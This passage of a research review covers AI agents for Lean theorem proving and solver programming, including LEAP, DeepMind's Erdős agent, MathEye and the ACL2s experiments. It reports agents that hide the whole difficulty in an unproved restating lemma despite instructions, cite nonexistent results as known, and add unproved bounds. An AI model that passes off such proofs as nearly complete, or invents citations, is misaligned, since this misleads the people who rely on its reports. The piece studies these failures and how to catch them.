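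In the second row, Gemini had a correct proof to translate but wrote its whole translation in one pass, and it solved no more problems than it did without the plan. Feedback alone raised the number solved on the easier set from 6 to 11, with far fewer attempts. Planning and feedback together raised it to 22, and sharing lemmas raised it to 25. But the last two rows count a problem as solved if either of two runs succeeded, and these runs used much more computation than a single proof with 20 revisions, so planning explains only part of the jump from 11 to 22. The test of sharing lemmas was cleaner because the rest of the workflow stayed the same, and sharing them added five problems on the harder set.

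LEAP also solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in at most two runs each. Gemini solved none of them with 128 independent proofs.

The third step, the review, addresses moves that are valid but make no progress. When Kung and colleagues removed it, the system failed all eight runs on one of the hardest Putnam problems. In one failure, the goal was to show that two sets of permutations have the same size. The model unfolded the definitions to get an equivalent statement, then proposed a lemma that folded them back up into the original goal. Lean accepted this because each statement implies the next, and the system repeated the same plan until its budget ran out. A text comparison would have caught this exact copy, but catching a restatement in different words takes some mathematical judgment. The test shows what the review can prevent, but it covers only one problem, so it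 doesn't show how often the review matters.

Strong models may not need a planning system. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave models an efficient connection to Lean and a loop that keeps them working, with no prescribed plan or search. In this loop, GPT-5.2 solved the same 12 Putnam problems in one run each, and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598 of the 672 PutnamBench problems in single runs at about $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect, which has separate agents prove the lemmas of a planned graph, solved 597 with the same model at about $1.47 per problem. It used up to four runs per problem and started from English proofs.

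The models in h1 can still plan in their own reasoning and add lemmas to the file. After each failed submission, a model call also summarizes verified progress, lessons and useful lemma names. A language model still provides the direction, but the surrounding program no longer determines its form.

### Nine of 353 Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left more than a thousand open problems, and volunteers have written Lean statements for some of them. In May 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running an agent on all 353 statements then available. The agent solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars per problem. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent works.

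In one program, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro revise unfinished Lean proofs. They can send individual goals to AlphaProof, a specialized prover, and build on each other's attempts. Lean's check of an unfinished proof doesn't measure how close the proof is to completion, so a cheaper model compares attempts in pairs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The program turns the results into chess-style ratings and uses them to choose which attempts to develop.

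The researchers then tested a basic agent on the nine solved problems. It consisted of independent copies of Gemini that wrote proofs and revised them using Lean's messages, without AlphaProof, ratings or shared attempts. It solved all nine. It cost two to five times as much as the full agent on two of the hardest problems and about half as much on most of the others. Since the basic agent ran only on problems the full agent had solved, we can't tell whether it would have solved any of the other 344. With smaller Gemini models, the basic agent solved none of the nine, so the choice of model mattered more than the full agent's extra components.

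Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the highest-rated attempts on a sample of unsolved problems. The agent had often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. In other cases it relied on nonexistent results that it described as known. Lean accepted the outlines because the lemmas did imply the theorem. An outline with four of its five lemmas proved can look nearly finished when the fifth contains the entire problem. The comparing model had rated these attempts above the others, so it didn't reliably detect the flaw either.

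The result of nine out of 353 came from models of early 2026, and later systems have done better on similar tasks. Kung and colleagues solved the same nine problems with LEAP. On five Erdős problems, one long run of h1 did better than three runs of DeepMind's basic agent, at a lower average cost per success. The DeepMind team had also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. In August, *OEIS Open* (2026) reported that newer models in a simple agent had settled between 22% and 30% of the same 492 at a similar cost. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the 44 included only conjectures that reviewers had judged correctly formalized and previously unproved.

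### Keeping the outline when a step fails

MathEye, a system by Chen and colleagues, starts from proofs with a good outline and a few broken steps. When Lean rejects part of a proof, MathEye replaces the smallest block around the error with `sorry` and runs Lean again. If the error remains, it replaces the next larger block. The result is a proof that is valid outside its gaps.

The main example is the theorem that, for an odd function f with a continuous derivative, the integral of f² from −1 to 1 is at most the integral of (f′)². The model's outline was sound, but in the first step its proofs that f(0) = 0 and that the integral of f′ from 0 to x is f(x) − f(0) failed in Lean. Lean accepted the rest of the step when placeholders replaced those two proofs.

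MathEye then asks a person to confirm what is missing. It builds a graph of which statements depend on which, and uses Z3 to find the set of statements that would complete the proof with the least effort. A language model helps estimate the effort by rating the difficulty of each statement. In the example, MathEye could ask about the two facts separately, but it takes less effort to ask one question about the statement they support, which is whether f(x) equals the integral of f′ from 0 to x. The person answers yes or no and never sees any Lean code.

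MathEye completed 28 of 30 theorems from graduate qualifying exams. Five language models, which could use Lean's messages to revise their proofs for up to 20 minutes, solved 9 between them. MathEye asked a median of five questions per theorem, which took mathematics students about three minutes to answer. It asked 187 questions in total, and asking about every gap would have taken 416.

These 28 proofs rest on weaker evidence than an ordinary Lean proof, because any claim a person confirms enters the proof as an assumption. The study recorded how long the students took to answer but not whether they were right. The method also has a version of the problem in the Erdős study. MathEye could complete a proof just by asking a person whether the full theorem is true, and only the estimated difficulty of that question steers it towards smaller ones. If the model's outline takes the wrong approach,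 filling the gaps won't produce a proof.

### Letting the prover divide the problem

A prover's own automation can also provide direction. Medley and Manolios built test problems by joining two functions with a switch that makes the combined function behave like one or the other. If each function has a measure, the sum of the two measures works for the combined function. But gpt-oss-120b often failed on combinations of functions it could handle separately, and explaining how the functions were joined made little difference.

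ACL2s has the opposite strengths. It is good at splitting a function into separate loops, but it often can't find a measure for a loop. The researchers therefore let ACL2s do the splitting. When it can't handle a loop, the model proposes a measure and revises it using the prover's feedback. The accepted measure goes back to ACL2s as a hint, and the process repeats until the proof is complete. With 30 minutes per problem, the combination solved 39% more problems than the model alone and more than three times as many as ACL2s alone. Running the two separately and accepting whichever proof came first added only nine problems to the model's total.

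The test favoured this design because the researchers made the problems by joining separate loops, which is the structure ACL2s looks for. The gain on ordinary programs could be smaller.

The same study shows that a model can get stuck even when it knows where its answer fails. In one run, gpt-oss-120b considered the measure y + 1 + |y|, plus 3121 if y is zero or negative, and noted that it failed at y = 1. It then tried 3122, 3123 and 3124, noting the same failure each time, until it ran out of room to write. Raising the constant can't help, because the measure at y = 1 is always 3, and a larger constant can only increase the value that has to be smaller than 3. The counterexample showed that the measure was wrong, but the model also needed to see that no measure of this form would work.

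### When refinement keeps a bad strategy

Wang and colleagues measured a similar problem in the programs for scheduling, routing and packing. One prompt asked their models only for a correct program, and the other also asked for techniques to speed up the search. If a program crashed, gave badly formatted output or took longer than 30 seconds on a test case, the model received the failure message and revised the program, for up to four rounds. The table compares the first version that ran with the final one, over about 4,500 cases.

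| Program | Right answers, first working version | Right answers, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Own search, asked for correctness | 40.3% | 41.8% |
| Own search, also asked for speed | 43.1% | 42.9% |
| CP-SAT, asked for correctness | 43.5% | 47.1% |
| CP-SAT, also asked for speed | 45.4% | 46.8% |

Most of the gains came from fixing programs that had crashed or given badly formatted output. Refinement didn't make programs faster, though it was meant to fix slowness too. When the prompts asked for speed, accuracy rose less or fell slightly, though the drop of 0.2 points is too small to mean much by itself. Wang and colleagues attribute these results to the models' tendency to keep the search technique they had started with. The prompts may have encouraged that tendency, because each refinement prompt repeated the original request for speed techniques.

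Some of those techniques were harmful. On a problem about printing with several templates, GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, put a bound it had not proved on certain quantities. The bound excluded the best solution in some cases, and accuracy on the problem fell from 100% with the plain prompt to 43%.

The loop couldn't have corrected this kind of mistake, because it tested only whether the program ran in time and gave output in the right format, not whether its answers were right. An error in the constraints can go unnoticed for the same reason. In an audit of 750 wrong answers from CP-SAT programs, 38% were wrong mainly because the model had left out a requirement. CP-SAT solved the remaining constraints correctly and reported success, so there was no error message to prompt a repair. Wang and colleagues recommend that models state only the variables, constraints and objective, and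 leave the search to the solver. They also recommend separately checking any technique a model adds to speed up the search before using it.
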